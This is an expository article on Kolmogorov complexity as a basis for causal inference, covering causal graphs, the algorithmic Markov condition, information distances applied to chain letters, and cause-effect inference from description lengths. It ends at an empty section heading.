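# Kolmogorov complexity as a measure of causal structure, and the computable tests used in its place

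## Causal graphs and shortest descriptions

Kolmogorov complexity is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object and then halts. The object may be a text, a genome or a column of measurements, encoded as a string of zeros and ones. If two objects have a shorter description together than apart, they have something in common, and a causal link is one possible reason. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008) built a theory of causal inference on this idea in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, drawing on graphs of cause and effect from statistics and the theory of shortest descriptions from computer science. No general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, so researchers use statistical tests, restricted codes and file compressors instead.

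### Causal graphs

A causal graph is a diagram of variables in which arrows run from direct causes to their effects, and following the arrows never leads back to the same variable. Pearl (2009), in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, gives an example with five variables: the season, rain, whether a sprinkler is on, whether the pavement is wet, and whether it is slippery. The season affects both rain and the sprinkler, either of these can wet the pavement, and wetness makes it slippery. Rain and the sprinkler, as direct causes of wetness, are its parents. A variable's descendants are the variables reached from it by following arrows, and the rest are its non-descendants, so the season and the sprinkler are non-descendants of rain. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables are included. If wetness were left out, arrows would run straight from rain and the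 sprinkler to slipperiness.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Models* traces causal modeling to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. The computer scientist Judea Pearl supplied the standard rule for reading independences off a graph. *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, gives both axioms that relate graphs to probabilities and algorithms that search for a graph in data.

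The link between a causal graph's arrows and data starts from a principle that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed in 1956. If two events occur together more often than chance would predict, then either one causes the other or both have a common cause. In the second case, the events are independent once we know whether the common cause occurred. Reichenbach's example is a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), the food is tainted on 10% of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 on those nights and 0.1 on the others. Each is therefore ill on 17% of nights. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on 2.9% of nights (0.17²), but both are ill on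 7.3%. The illnesses are independent among the nights with tainted food, and also among the nights without it. The principle describes the pattern across nights and doesn't establish the cause on any particular night. When both actors are ill, the chance that the food was tainted is about 88%.

The philosopher Elliott Sober objected that sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so high values of each fall in the same years with no apparent common cause. The usual reply is that yearly readings of a rising quantity are not independent draws from one unchanging distribution (an i.i.d., or independent and identically distributed, sample), so a correlation among them does not estimate a probability. As the encyclopedia entry points out, a strict reading of this reply would also rule out the theatre troupe example, because an actor who is ill tonight is more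 likely to be ill tomorrow. Entangled particles in quantum mechanics pose a separate and harder problem for the principle.

With three variables, two arrows can meet in the middle in three ways:

- In a chain, X → Y → Z, the two ends are dependent, and they become independent once we know Y.
- A fork, X ← Y → Z, behaves in the same way. The theatre troupe is a fork.
- In a collider, X → Y ← Z, the ends are independent to begin with and become dependent once we know Y.

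Colliders tend to surprise people. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the sprinkler runs, so the sprinkler and the rain are independent. If the pavement is wet and it has not rained, the sprinkler was probably on. Pearl gives the example of a graduate school that admits people with either high grades or unusual musical talent. Among its students, grades and musical talent are negatively correlated, even if they are unrelated in the general population.

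D-separation extends this to graphs of any size. A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider whose middle variable and all its descendants are outside Z. If Z blocks every path between X and Y, it d-separates them, and X and Y are independent given Z in every distribution that fits the graph. In Pearl's example, two paths connect rain and sprinkler. Knowing the season blocks the path that runs through it. The other path has a collider at the wet pavement, so it is blocked unless we learn that the pavement is wet or that it is slippery.

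### From graph to probabilities and back

A distribution "fits" a graph when it satisfies the statistical Markov condition: given its parents, each variable is independent of all its other non-descendants. An equivalent form is a product, with one factor per variable:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

Even in this small case, the product form needs only 17 free numbers, compared with 63 for an unrestricted table. Season has four values and the other four variables have two each, so the table covers 64 combinations.

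The main argument that real causes obey the Markov condition is a theorem. It assumes that each variable is a fixed function of its parents and its own noise term, and that the noise terms are jointly independent. The proof adds each noise term to the graph as an extra parent. In the enlarged graph, the parents of each original variable determine its value, so the condition holds trivially for these variables. Each noise term is independent of its non-descendants, because those are all functions of the other noise terms. The enlarged graph therefore satisfies the Markov condition, and by d-separation the original graph does too.

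The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the noise terms are independent. This assumption fails if the graph omits a common cause of two of its variables. Spirtes and colleagues give the example of a mixed sample of lead and copper pennies. Density and conductivity are independent within each metal but dependent in the mixture, because the metal is a missing common cause. Justifying the independence of causally unconnected noise terms requires an appeal to something like Reichenbach's principle, so the theorem does not prove that principle from scratch, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. It does show that a modest-looking assumption about the noise implies every independence that d-separation identifies in the graph.

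The Markov condition implies only that certain variables are independent, never that they are dependent, so a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables is compatible with any data. To choose among graphs, researchers add a second assumption, faithfulness, which says that the distribution contains no independences beyond those the Markov condition implies. Violating faithfulness takes a coincidence. For example, if a drug raises blood pressure directly and lowers it by exactly the same amount through a second route, the drug and blood pressure are independent even though the first causes the second. Janzing and Schölkopf recount the usual defence of the assumption. For variables with finitely many values, the probabilities P(variable | parents) are the coordinates of a space, and the unfaithful settings form a slice of lower dimension, with zero volume. Settings drawn independently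 from a density on that space will almost surely miss the slice. This argument is good as long as the settings arise in roughly that way and nobody has tuned them to make effects cancel.

Even with both assumptions and unlimited data, the directions of some arrows stay undetermined. Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov-equivalent, and independence tests cannot distinguish them. Thomas Verma and Pearl proved in 1990 that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they join the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not joined by an arrow. The chain X → Y → Z, the reversed chain and the fork therefore form one class, and the collider is the only member of its class. In the pavement example, data cannot determine the direction of the arrow between season and rain, but they can determine that of the arrow from rain to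 wetness, because reversing it would change the set of colliders.

For two variables the outcome is as bad as it could be. Neither X → Y nor Y → X implies any independence, and every joint distribution splits both ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y).

Marx and Vreeken (2021), in *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect*, point out that the general problem of inferring a causal graph reduces to the two-variable problem, since orienting the edges that independence tests leave undirected means telling cause from effect in a pair of variables.

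Janzing and Schölkopf list another limitation besides Markov equivalence. Everything so far assumes repeated draws from one distribution, but people often infer causes from single objects. For example, a teacher who finds the same odd paragraph in two essays suspects copying, even without a sample of essay pairs from which to estimate a probability.

### The length of the shortest program

Andrey Kolmogorov had a similar complaint about the probabilistic theory of information. He wrote that it suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but that he did not see how to apply it to the information in a novel, or in a translation of the novel relative to the original. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, quote the passage and credit three people with independently developing an alternative based on program length. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory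 of Inductive Inference, Part I*, assigned prior probabilities to sequences according to the lengths of the programs that produce them. In 1965, Kolmogorov proposed measuring the information in an individual object by program length. Gregory Chaitin published his version in 1969.

Kolmogorov complexity is defined relative to a fixed universal Turing machine. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and a universal one can imitate any other when given a description of it. The fixed machine's programs are binary strings, none of which is the beginning of another, so the machine can tell where a program ends. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and halts. The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input, where y does not count towards the program's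 length.

Choosing another machine would change the complexities, but only by a bounded amount. A LISP programmer can produce any string by combining its shortest Java program with a translator from Java to LISP, whose length is the same for every string. The same holds in the other direction, so the two complexities differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. *Information vs Dimension* (2024) gives the general result that for every machine M of this kind, there is a constant d such that K(x) ≤ K_M(x) + d for all x. Most equations in the field hold "up to a constant", meaning apart from a term that does not depend on the strings compared. The constant hardly matters for long strings, but a translator can easily be longer than a string of a few hundred bits, and for such strings the value of K depends heavily on the machine.

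A string of 1,000 zeros usually has a much shorter description than a record of 1,000 fair coin tosses. A short fixed program can print "0" any given number of times, and the number 1,000 takes about 18 bits in a code that marks its own end, so the complexity of the zeros is about 18 bits plus a constant. For the coin tosses, we can always use a program that contains the whole string, which takes a little over 1,000 bits, and we can hardly ever do better. Of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length, at most 2⁹⁹⁰ have a program of 990 bits or fewer, so the chance that the tosses can be compressed by even ten bits is below one in a thousand. A string with no visible pattern can still have a short program, as the first 1,000 binary digits of π do.

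The shortest program that outputs x is called the shortest description of x and written x*. Anyone with x* can run it to get x and measure its length to get K(x). Anyone who knows both x and K(x) can find x* by running all programs of length K(x) side by side, a few steps each in turn, until one halts with output x. So x* is equivalent to the pair of x and K(x), which contains slightly more information than x alone because no program can compute K(x) from x in general.

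The second fact is the chain rule,

K(x,y) = K(x) + K(y|x*) up to a constant,

where K(x,y) is the complexity of the pair. Half of it is easy. Write down x*, follow it with the shortest program that produces y from x*, and the result is a program for the pair, so the left side cannot exceed the right by more than a constant. That no cleverer joint program beats this is much harder to prove. Kolmogorov and Leonid Levin first proved a version with a logarithmic error. The star matters for the exactness. Put K(x) in the place of y: the pair of x and K(x) costs no more than x* does, yet K(K(x)|x) can grow to nearly the logarithm of the length of x, so the rule with plain x in the condition would be off by that much. For a 1,000-bit string this is about ten bits at worst, apart from the constant.

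### Entropy, and how the two theories meet

Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948 measures a source of messages and not the message. The entropy of a random variable X is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)),

the sum running over its possible values. Shannon proved that, when no codeword is the beginning of another, the best code for X uses on average at least H(X) bits per value and at most one bit more. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. The leading lady's health, with a 17% chance of illness, has 0.66 bits per night. The difference from K is plain in a source that can send only two messages, each of them a long novel: its entropy is at most 1 bit, while both novels may have enormous complexity.

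Statistical mutual information is the saving from coding two variables together,

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y),

and it is zero exactly when X and Y are independent. For the two actors it comes to about 0.06 bits per night. Given the state of the food, it is zero.

For i.i.d. samples the two measures agree in the long run. Let x be a string of n symbols drawn independently from a distribution over an alphabet of A symbols. Janzing and Schölkopf cite the bounds

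H ≤ E[K(x|n)] / n ≤ H + (A log₂ n)/n + c/n,

where E is the expected value and c a constant. The extra terms shrink as n grows, so the expected complexity per symbol tends to the entropy. A record of the leading lady's health over 1,000 nights has an expected complexity of at least 658 bits and at most about 678 plus the constant.

The agreement between complexity and entropy does not depend on i.i.d. sampling. For any computable distribution P with finite entropy, the expected value of K is at least the entropy, because the shortest programs form a prefix code and no prefix code has an expected length below the entropy. It exceeds the entropy by at most K(P), the complexity of the distribution itself, plus a constant, because one way to describe x is to describe P and then give the codeword for x in a code built for P. The two quantities are therefore close when P is simple, but they can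 be far apart when P is complicated. For example, a distribution that puts all its weight on one incompressible string has zero entropy, but that string's complexity is at least its length.

Grünwald and Vitányi also report that a linear equation or inequality holds for all Shannon entropies if and only if it holds for all Kolmogorov complexities, up to an error logarithmic in the length of the strings. Conditional independence can be written as a linear equation in entropies, since X and Y are independent given Z exactly when H(X,Z) + H(Y,Z) = H(X,Y,Z) + H(Z). Replacing H with K gives an equation for three individual strings that involves no probabilities.

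## When two objects share a causal history

Janzing and Schölkopf built their theory on this replacement of entropy by complexity, first in a 2008 preprint and then in a 2010 journal article. The nodes of their causal graphs are strings that describe individual objects, such as a text, a genome or the pattern on a carpet, so the theory needs no repeated sampling.

### Information shared by two strings

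The algorithmic mutual information of two strings x and y is the number of bits that the shortest description of x saves in describing y:

I(x:y) = K(y) − K(y|x*).

By the chain rule, K(y|x*) equals K(x,y) − K(x) up to a constant, so

I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y) up to a constant.

The second form is symmetric in x and y. If two essays each have a complexity of 20,000 bits, and the shortest program that outputs both is 38,000 bits long, they share 2,000 bits, regardless of which was written first.

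Shared information in this sense includes similarities that no practical statistical test would find. Suppose a message x has a complexity of 100,000 bits, and y is x encrypted with a 256-bit key. If the encryption is good, y looks like noise to anyone without the key. But a short program containing the key turns y back into x, so K(x|y*) is at most 256 bits plus a constant, and x and y share more than 99,700 bits minus that constant. Janzing and Schölkopf use encryption to illustrate that detecting shared information means searching through the possible rules for deriving one object from another.

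For i.i.d. samples, the algorithmic measure agrees with the statistical one. If we draw n pairs of symbols from a joint distribution of X and Y, and collect the first symbols in x and the second in y, the expected value of I(x:y)/n tends to I(X;Y). For a single pair of strings drawn from any computable distribution P, the bounds are looser. Up to constants,

I(X;Y) − K(P) ≤ E[I(x:y)] ≤ I(X;Y) + 2K(P).

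So the two measures can differ widely when the distribution is complicated. In a version of one of Janzing and Schölkopf's constructions, a row of 1,000 coins contains some biased towards heads and some towards tails, in an order that takes 1,000 bits to describe. One person tosses the whole row many times and records the results as x. Another person does the same with a second row, biased in the same order, and records y. The tosses in one row are independent of those in the other, so the statistical mutual information is zero. Yet we can read the order of the biases off x, and knowing it saves about 1,000 bits in describing y. Those bits indicate a link between the two rows of coins, perhaps a common manufacturer, rather than between the tosses.

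### The causal principle

If I(x:y) is significantly greater than zero, then x influenced y, y influenced x, or some third object influenced both. This is Janzing and Schölkopf's causal principle, which adapts Reichenbach's principle of the common cause to single objects. In their account, how many bits are significant depends on the context. Steudel and Ay (2010), in *Information-theoretic inference of common ancestors*, illustrate the principle with two carpets that have the same pattern. If the pattern is intricate enough, we suspect that one company made both.

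A shared pattern has to be complex to be evidence of a causal link. Suppose that someone asks two people to write down 1,000 binary digits each, and both write 1100100100001111110… These are the first binary digits of π, which a short program can produce, so the string's complexity is only about 18 bits plus a constant. The information that two identical strings share equals the complexity of either one, which here is almost nothing. The match is therefore no evidence that the two people conferred, though they may have. If both had written the same record of 1,000 coin tosses, they would have shared about 1,000 bits. Janzing and Schölkopf conclude that the length of a common pattern is a poor guide to whether it needs a causal explanation.

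The same reasoning helps with Sober's example of sea levels and bread prices. Both rise steadily, but that shared pattern takes very few bits to describe. If their slopes and yearly fluctuations are unrelated, the two series share almost no algorithmic information, however strongly they correlate, and the principle does not require a common cause.

The principle works in only one direction, because objects can be causally linked and still share no information. This is the algorithmic version of a failure of faithfulness. Suppose we encrypt a 1,000-bit message by tossing a coin for each bit to decide whether to flip it. The key records the tosses, so it is as long as the message. The encrypted text depends causally on the message, yet for nearly all keys the two share no information except their length. The key and the message together determine the encrypted text, but neither alone helps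 describe it.

We also can't determine which of the three explanations is right from the amount of shared information. In the extreme case, one string is a perfect copy of the other, so a constant-length program produces each from the other, and nothing in their contents identifies the original. Doubrovinski (2026) encounters this problem in *Individuality from information and intervention* with cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update by one fixed rule. He distinguishes identical patterns by intervening on them, since changing one copy alters its own future but need not alter the other's.

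### Relative to what we already know

The genomes of two unrelated people share a lot of information because both are human. The causal principle is correct here, since the two people do have distant common ancestors. But a court deciding a paternity case wants to know about a more recent connection. Janzing and Schölkopf solve this by describing the genomes using a string h, a code that compresses human genomes as well as possible. Without h, the genomes share at least about K(h) bits. Given h, the features common to all humans take almost no extra bits to describe, so any substantial information that the two genomes still share suggests a closer relationship.

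Whether two objects "have a causal link" is therefore relative to background knowledge, which someone has to choose. If the background includes too much, every link disappears. For example, if h contains the first genome in full, the two genomes share nothing further. Janzing and Schölkopf point out that statistics has the same relativity, though less visibly. Whether height and income are dependent can vary with the population, for example with whether it includes all ages or only one age group, and researchers usually choose the population before the analysis. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, applies the idea to self-reproducing patterns. His measures are relative to the automaton's update rule, because otherwise a pattern's information would include what the rule supplied.

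### The algorithmic Markov condition

To go beyond pairs, we need the information that x and y share once we know a third string z:

I(x:y|z) = K(y|z) − K(y|x, K(x|z), z).

Up to a constant, this equals the symmetric expression K(x|z) + K(y|z) − K(x,y|z). The extra K(x|z) in the definition does the same job as the star in x*, which is to keep the error constant. If we condition on the shortest description z*, the chain rule turns the expression into four ordinary complexities:

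I(x:y|z*) = K(x,z) + K(y,z) − K(x,y,z) − K(z) up to a constant.

The strings x and y are algorithmically independent given z when this quantity is close to zero.

Now take a causal graph whose nodes are the strings x₁, …, xₙ. Write paⱼ for the parents of xⱼ taken together, and paⱼ* for their shortest joint description. The algorithmic Markov condition has three forms, all of which hold up to a constant:

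- Recursive form: K(x₁, …, xₙ) = K(x₁|pa₁*) + … + K(xₙ|paₙ*). The best way to describe all the objects is to describe how each arises from its direct causes.
- Local form: given paⱼ*, each string xⱼ shares no information with its non-descendants.
- Global form: if a set of strings R d-separates S from T, then I(S:T|R*) = 0.

A chain of three documents, x → y → z, shows how the forms work. Let x be 1,000 coin tosses. The writer of y copies 600 of these bits and adds 300 new tosses, so K(y) = 900. The writer of z, who sees only y, copies 200 of the bits that came from x and 100 of the bits new in y, then adds 500 new tosses, so K(z) = 800. These counts leave out constants and the few bits that record lengths and positions.

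The recursive form adds 1,000 bits for x, 300 for y given x, and 500 for z given y. The total of 1,800 is the number of different tosses in the three documents, so the recursive form holds. The ends of the chain share 200 bits, since 1,000 + 800 − 1,600 = 200. Once we know y they share none:

I(x:z|y*) = 1,300 + 1,400 − 1,800 − 900 = 0.

x and z share 200 bits of information, which rules out the collider x → y ← z, because that structure would require them to share none when y is not given.

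Now suppose that the writer of z also had a copy of x and took from it 150 bits that do not appear in y. The joint complexity is still 1,800 bits, because the copied bits add no new tosses. But describing z from y alone now takes 650 bits, so the sum for the chain rises to 1,950. The surplus of 150 bits equals I(x:z|y*) and means that the chain is wrong. Adding an arrow from x to z corrects the graph, because describing z from both of its parents takes 500 bits, which brings the sum back to 1,800.

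Without the extra copying, two other graphs fit as well as the chain. The fork x ← y → z gives 900 + 400 + 500 = 1,800 bits, and the reversed chain gives 800 + 600 + 400 = 1,800 bits. Markov-equivalent graphs are as hard to tell apart with single objects as with samples, so finding the direction of the arrows requires a further principle.

### Why the three forms are equivalent

The global form implies the local one because a node's parents d-separate it from its other non-descendants. The local form in turn implies the recursive one. If the strings are listed so that causes come before effects, repeated use of the chain rule splits the joint complexity into a sum of each string's complexity given all the earlier ones. The strings before xⱼ include its parents and none of its descendants. By the local form, the earlier strings that are not parents don't shorten the description of xⱼ once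 its parents are given, so each term reduces to K(xⱼ|paⱼ*).

To prove the remaining step, from recursive to global, Janzing and Schölkopf give each string, conditional on its parents, a probability proportional to 2 to the power −K(xⱼ|paⱼ*). The product of these factors is an ordinary distribution that satisfies the statistical Markov condition, so d-separation implies independence in it. They then show that the negative logarithms of its probabilities equal the strings' complexities, up to a constant. When the probabilities of S and T multiply, their complexities therefore add, which means that S and T are algorithmically independent.

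Steudel, Janzing and Schölkopf (2010), in *Causal Markov condition for submodular information measures*, found a shorter proof that avoids probabilities. They need only two properties: shared information is never negative, and it obeys a chain rule of its own,

I(x:y,w|z) = I(x:y|z) + I(x:w|y,z).

These imply the semi-graphoid axioms, a short list of rules for reasoning about independence. One of them is that if x is independent of y and w together, then x is independent of y alone. Verma and Pearl had already proved that the local condition implies the global one for any notion of independence that obeys these axioms.

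Kolmogorov complexity obeys these axioms only approximately. Doubrovinski showed that when the condition is the string z itself, each use of an axiom can add an error that grows with the logarithm of the strings' lengths. Conditioning on z*, the shortest description of z, keeps the error constant, which follows from the formula with four complexities above. Janzing and Schölkopf use shortest descriptions mainly because they give a neater theorem. They also treat the number of nodes as a constant. In a graph with hundreds of short strings, the accumulated errors could exceed the information in the strings.

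### Strings computed from their causes

The algorithmic Markov condition is a postulate, and Janzing and Schölkopf support it in the same way as others support the statistical one, with a model of how causes work. In their algorithmic model of causality, a program qⱼ of constant length computes each string from its parents and an additional input:

xⱼ = qⱼ(paⱼ, nⱼ).

The inputs n₁, …, nₙ act as noise. They are jointly independent, meaning that none shares algorithmic information with the others taken together. In the chain of documents, the inputs are the 1,000, 300 and 500 new coin tosses, and the programs are instructions to copy and paste.

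The proof that this model implies the Markov condition follows the statistical proof, with programs in place of functions. Once we add each nⱼ to the graph as a parent of xⱼ, a constant-length program computes xⱼ from its parents, so xⱼ shares no information with any other object given those parents. A constant-length program can also compute all the non-descendants of nⱼ from the other inputs, so nⱼ shares no information with its non-descendants. The enlarged graph therefore satisfies the condition, and by d-separation the original graph does too.

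To argue that the model is general, Janzing and Schölkopf appeal to the physicist David Deutsch's version of the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can simulate every physical process. Mathematics allows links between strings that no program could produce, for example if y is the number K(x), but they find it hard to believe that a real mechanism could work like this. They make an exception for quantum physics, because objects that exchange quantum systems may transmit information that strings of bits cannot express.

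The independence of the inputs matters more to the argument than their computability. We can also include each nⱼ in its program, which makes the programs long but mutually independent. *Non-statistical notions of independence in causal discovery* (Janzing, 2019) accordingly treats the input as a description of the mechanism that produces xⱼ from its parents. If two objects that are unconnected in the graph come from the same complicated program, they share information and the Markov condition fails. Janzing and Schölkopf reply that such a graph is incomplete, since the resemblance between the programs needs a causal explanation. They admit that justifying this reply by the causal principle would be circular, because that principle is a special case of the condition they are trying to prove. So they adopt the independence of mechanisms as a first principle. The statistical version of the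 theorem likewise has to assume that causally unconnected noise is independent.

In practice, some of the relevant objects are usually missing. Steudel and Ay proved a version of the common cause principle for many objects that applies when the observed strings are only part of a larger causal graph. For any n strings and a whole number c smaller than n, if the sum of the strings' complexities, divided by c, exceeds their joint complexity by more than a constant, then at least c + 1 of them have a common ancestor. A string counts as its own ancestor, so the common ancestor may be one of the observed strings. For three strings of 1,000 bits each and c = 2, the threshold is a joint complexity of 1,500 bits. Below it, a single source must have influenced all three. At exactly 1,500 bits, three separate sources of 500 bits could account for the data, each feeding a different pair of strings.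 Pairwise comparisons cannot distinguish these cases, because every pair of strings may share information in both.

### Information distances and family trees

An older way of using complexity to reconstruct history is to compare objects two at a time. The information distance between x and y is the length of the shortest program that computes each from the other, and it equals the larger of K(x|y) and K(y|x) up to a logarithmic term. It is a poor measure of causal connection. Two books of a million bits that share 100,000 bits are 900,000 bits apart, while two unrelated notes of 1,000 bits are only 1,000 bits apart. Dividing by the joint complexity corrects for size:

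d(x,y) = (K(x|y*) + K(y|x*)) / K(x,y) = 1 − I(x:y)/K(x,y) up to a small error.

This distance runs from 0 for identical strings to 1 for strings that share nothing.

Bennett, Li and Ma (2003), in *Chain Letters & Evolutionary Histories*, tried the approach on 33 versions of a chain letter that circulated as photocopies between 1980 and 1995. Each letter has about 2,000 characters, and people introduced errors when they retyped copies that had become illegible. A standard method from genetics, which lines up matching passages in order, did badly, partly because two letters had rearranged sentences. Even without those two, it grouped three short letters as close relatives merely because short letters have few differences. Bennett and colleagues instead compressed the letters separately and in pairs with GenCompress, a program for compressing genomes, and calculated the fraction of information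 that each pair shared, which is 1 − d(x,y) with compressed file sizes in place of K. Standard software converted the results into a tree. They had to choose its root by hand, near one of the oldest dated letters, because a symmetric measure contains no information about the direction of copying.

The tree was almost perfect, in that letters with the same feature nearly always ended up together. One exception was letter L28. Its story about a car otherwise occurs only in a late branch, but the letter also has the name "Gen. Welch" and the sum of $70,000, which belong to earlier letters. Bennett and colleagues concluded that somebody had composed L28, or its close relative L21, with two letters at hand, which a tree can't represent because it allows each letter only one parent.

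Janzing and Schölkopf explain why the problem is general. When information travels along several paths, two objects with no arrow between them can share more information than two objects joined by an arrow. Suppose that a letter s consists of 1,000 random bits. One person copies the first half into a letter m₁, another copies the second half into m₂, and each adds 500 bits. A fourth person copies both halves of s from m₁ and m₂ into a letter t and adds 200 bits. Then s and t share 1,000 bits, while s and m₁ share only 500. The distance from s to t is 0.17, while the distance from s to m₁ is 0.67 and that from m₁ to t is 0.71. A method that joins the closest pairs will link s directly to t, although the writer of t never saw s. Conditional information gives the right answer, because s and t share nothing given m₁ and m₂ together. Steudel and colleagues likewise use distances for trees and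 conditional information for graphs in which several paths connect two objects.

Distances are therefore safest to use when we have independent reason to expect a tree. We do for mitochondrial genomes, since they come from the mother alone. Bennett and colleagues' measure, applied to whole mitochondrial genomes from a range of mammals, placed primates closer to the group containing horses, whales and cats than to rodents, which agrees with other genetic evidence and with fossils. Languages fit a tree less well. Three researchers in Rome applied a similar method to 52 translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and it classified English as a Romance language because English took in so many French words after the Norman Conquest.

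Compression may have worked less well on the chain letters than the tree suggests. The blog post *Phylogenetics of chain letters?* (2019) redrew the same distances as a network, a diagram that can show conflicting groupings, and found the relationships "not particularly tree-like". It also objects that compression counts every shared feature, including those that two letters kept from a distant ancestor, whereas biologists infer descent from shared innovations. Conditioning on the ancestral letter would remove these inherited features, as the code h does for human genomes, but only if a copy of that letter survives.

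## Telling cause from effect by description length

The information that two strings share is the same in both directions, so we can't use it to determine which string is the cause. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow made this objection in *Kolmogorov Complexity and Causation* (2018), a blog post answering a reader's email. For a set of points (x, y) whose coordinates are causally linked, the reader had proposed comparing the shortest program that maps the x-values to the y-values with the shortest program for the reverse, and taking the direction of the shorter program as the causal one.

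Fortnow replied that this comparison need not reflect causation. If x consists of 3,000 random bits and y of 1,000 unrelated random bits, K(x|y) is about 3,000 and K(y|x) is about 1,000, so the comparison only shows which string is longer. Correcting for length gives the shared information again, which is symmetric. Fortnow also sketched a proof that no program can decide in general which of the two conditional complexities is larger, and concluded that "you can't avoid the controlled experiments".

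Larger data sets have the same problem. One commenter had objected that Fortnow considered only a single pair of strings, while the question concerned many points. Suppose we record the sex of 1,000 adults and their height to the nearest millimetre. The list of sexes takes at most about 1,000 bits, while the heights take about 8 bits each even if we know the sexes. The program that computes the sexes from the heights is therefore much shorter than the one that computes the heights from the sexes, and the reader's rule would imply that height causes sex.

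Another commenter pointed to Janzing and Schölkopf's theory, which compares descriptions of probability distributions instead of descriptions of data.

### Separate descriptions of source and machine

Suppose that X causes Y. Janzing and Schölkopf picture a source that emits x-values with the distribution P(X), and a machine that turns each x-value into a y-value according to the mechanism P(Y|X). These two distributions are lasting properties of the source and the machine, whatever value happens to pass between them. If they shared a lot of algorithmic information, the causal principle would require an explanation, for example that one engineer designed both. If there is no such link, then

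K(P(X,Y)) = K(P(X)) + K(P(Y|X)) up to a constant,

where the complexity of a distribution is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. This is the exact form of the independence of mechanisms for two variables. For a larger graph, the shortest description of the joint distribution consists of separate shortest descriptions of P(variable | parents), one for each variable. Jan Lemeire and E. Dirkx had already proposed this condition in 2006.

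Shared information is still symmetric, but the two causal hypotheses now concern different pairs of objects. If X is the cause, P(X) and P(Y|X) should be independent. If Y is the cause, P(Y) and P(X|Y) should be. Either pair determines the joint distribution, so neither sum of complexities can be smaller than K(P(X,Y)) by more than a constant. The true direction reaches this minimum, and therefore

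K(P(X)) + K(P(Y|X)) ≤ K(P(Y)) + K(P(X|Y)) up to a constant.

Sometimes both directions reach the minimum, and then the rule doesn't choose between them. In other cases neither direction reaches it, as with the two rows of 1,000 coins with biases in the same order. Let X be the result of tossing one row and Y the result of tossing the other. Describing P(X) takes 1,000 bits, and so does describing P(Y|X), which equals P(Y) because the tosses are independent. The sum is 2,000 bits in either direction, but the joint distribution takes only 1,000. A graph in which a third object fixes the order of the biases in both rows reaches 1,000 bits, so it is the better hypothesis. Biased selection of the data or causes that form a cycle can also keep both directions from reaching the minimum. Lemeire and Steenhaut (2010), in *Inference of Graphical Causal Models*, suggest a "meta-mechanism" that governs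 several mechanisms at once. Janzing and Schölkopf consider the ability to reject every candidate graph an advantage over known Bayesian methods, which rank models within a given class.

The postulate is easiest to believe for systems whose parts we can change separately. Janzing's *The principle of independent conditionals and the Arrow of Time* gives the example of a solar cell, where the cause is the amount of radiation and the effect is the power generated. Moving the cell into the shade changes only P(cause), and installing a more efficient cell changes only P(effect|cause). It is hard to think of an action that would change P(effect) but not P(cause|effect).

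Machine learning provides some indirect evidence. A program that learns to predict Y from X normally trains on pairs, but it may also receive x-values without their y-values, which give it more information about P(X). If X is the cause, P(X) contains no information about P(Y|X), so the extra x-values shouldn't help, though they might if X is the effect. Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf (2016), in *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law*, cite a survey that found successes only when X was the effect. They add that extra x-values can also help by showing where the predictions need to be most precise.

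### A mixture of two Gaussians

In Janzing and Schölkopf's first example, X is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and Y equals μ + λX plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. When λ is larger than σ, the distribution of Y has two peaks, one for each value of X.

In the direction X → Y, describing P(X) takes a constant number of bits, because a fair coin is simple. Describing P(Y|X) requires three numbers, μ, λ and σ. If these are unrelated and each takes 20 bits at the chosen precision, the two descriptions together take 60 bits plus a constant.

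In the direction Y → X, describing P(Y) takes the same three numbers, which is already 60 bits. The other factor is

P(X = 1|y) = ½ (1 + tanh(λ(y − μ)/σ²)).

P(X|Y) is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Its midpoint is μ and its steepness depends on λ/σ². If the ratio also takes 20 bits to describe, the curve takes 40. Adding the 60 bits for P(Y) gives 100. But the joint distribution takes only 60, so P(Y) and P(X|Y) share 40 bits of information. We reject Y → X without testing X → Y, because the shared information is itself evidence against Y → X.

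We can see why by building a system in which Y is the cause. A source emits y-values from a distribution with two humps, and a machine then outputs −1 or 1, with a probability that depends on y. To reproduce the joint distribution above, the curve giving the probability of 1 has to cross one half exactly midway between the humps, and its slope has to match their distance and width. If we set the curve's midpoint and slope without regard to the humps, the y-values that go with X = 1 no longer form a Gaussian. The joint distribution then takes the full 100 bits to describe, and Y → X becomes acceptable.

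The binary variable can also be the effect. Lemeire (2016), in *Conditional Independencies under the Algorithmic Independence of Conditionals*, discusses a Gaussian variable Y with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a variable X that equals 1 when Y exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose the threshold is 0.7. If X were the cause, its two values would produce the two pieces of a bell curve cut at 0.7. These pieces form a smooth curve only if X = 0 has a probability of about 0.758, and any other value leaves a jump at the cut. So we can compute P(X) from P(Y|X), and we reject X → Y as long as the threshold is complex enough. With a threshold of 0, the required probability is one half. Describing such a simple number separately adds no length to the description, so the rule rejects neither direction.

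### Distributions labelled by strings

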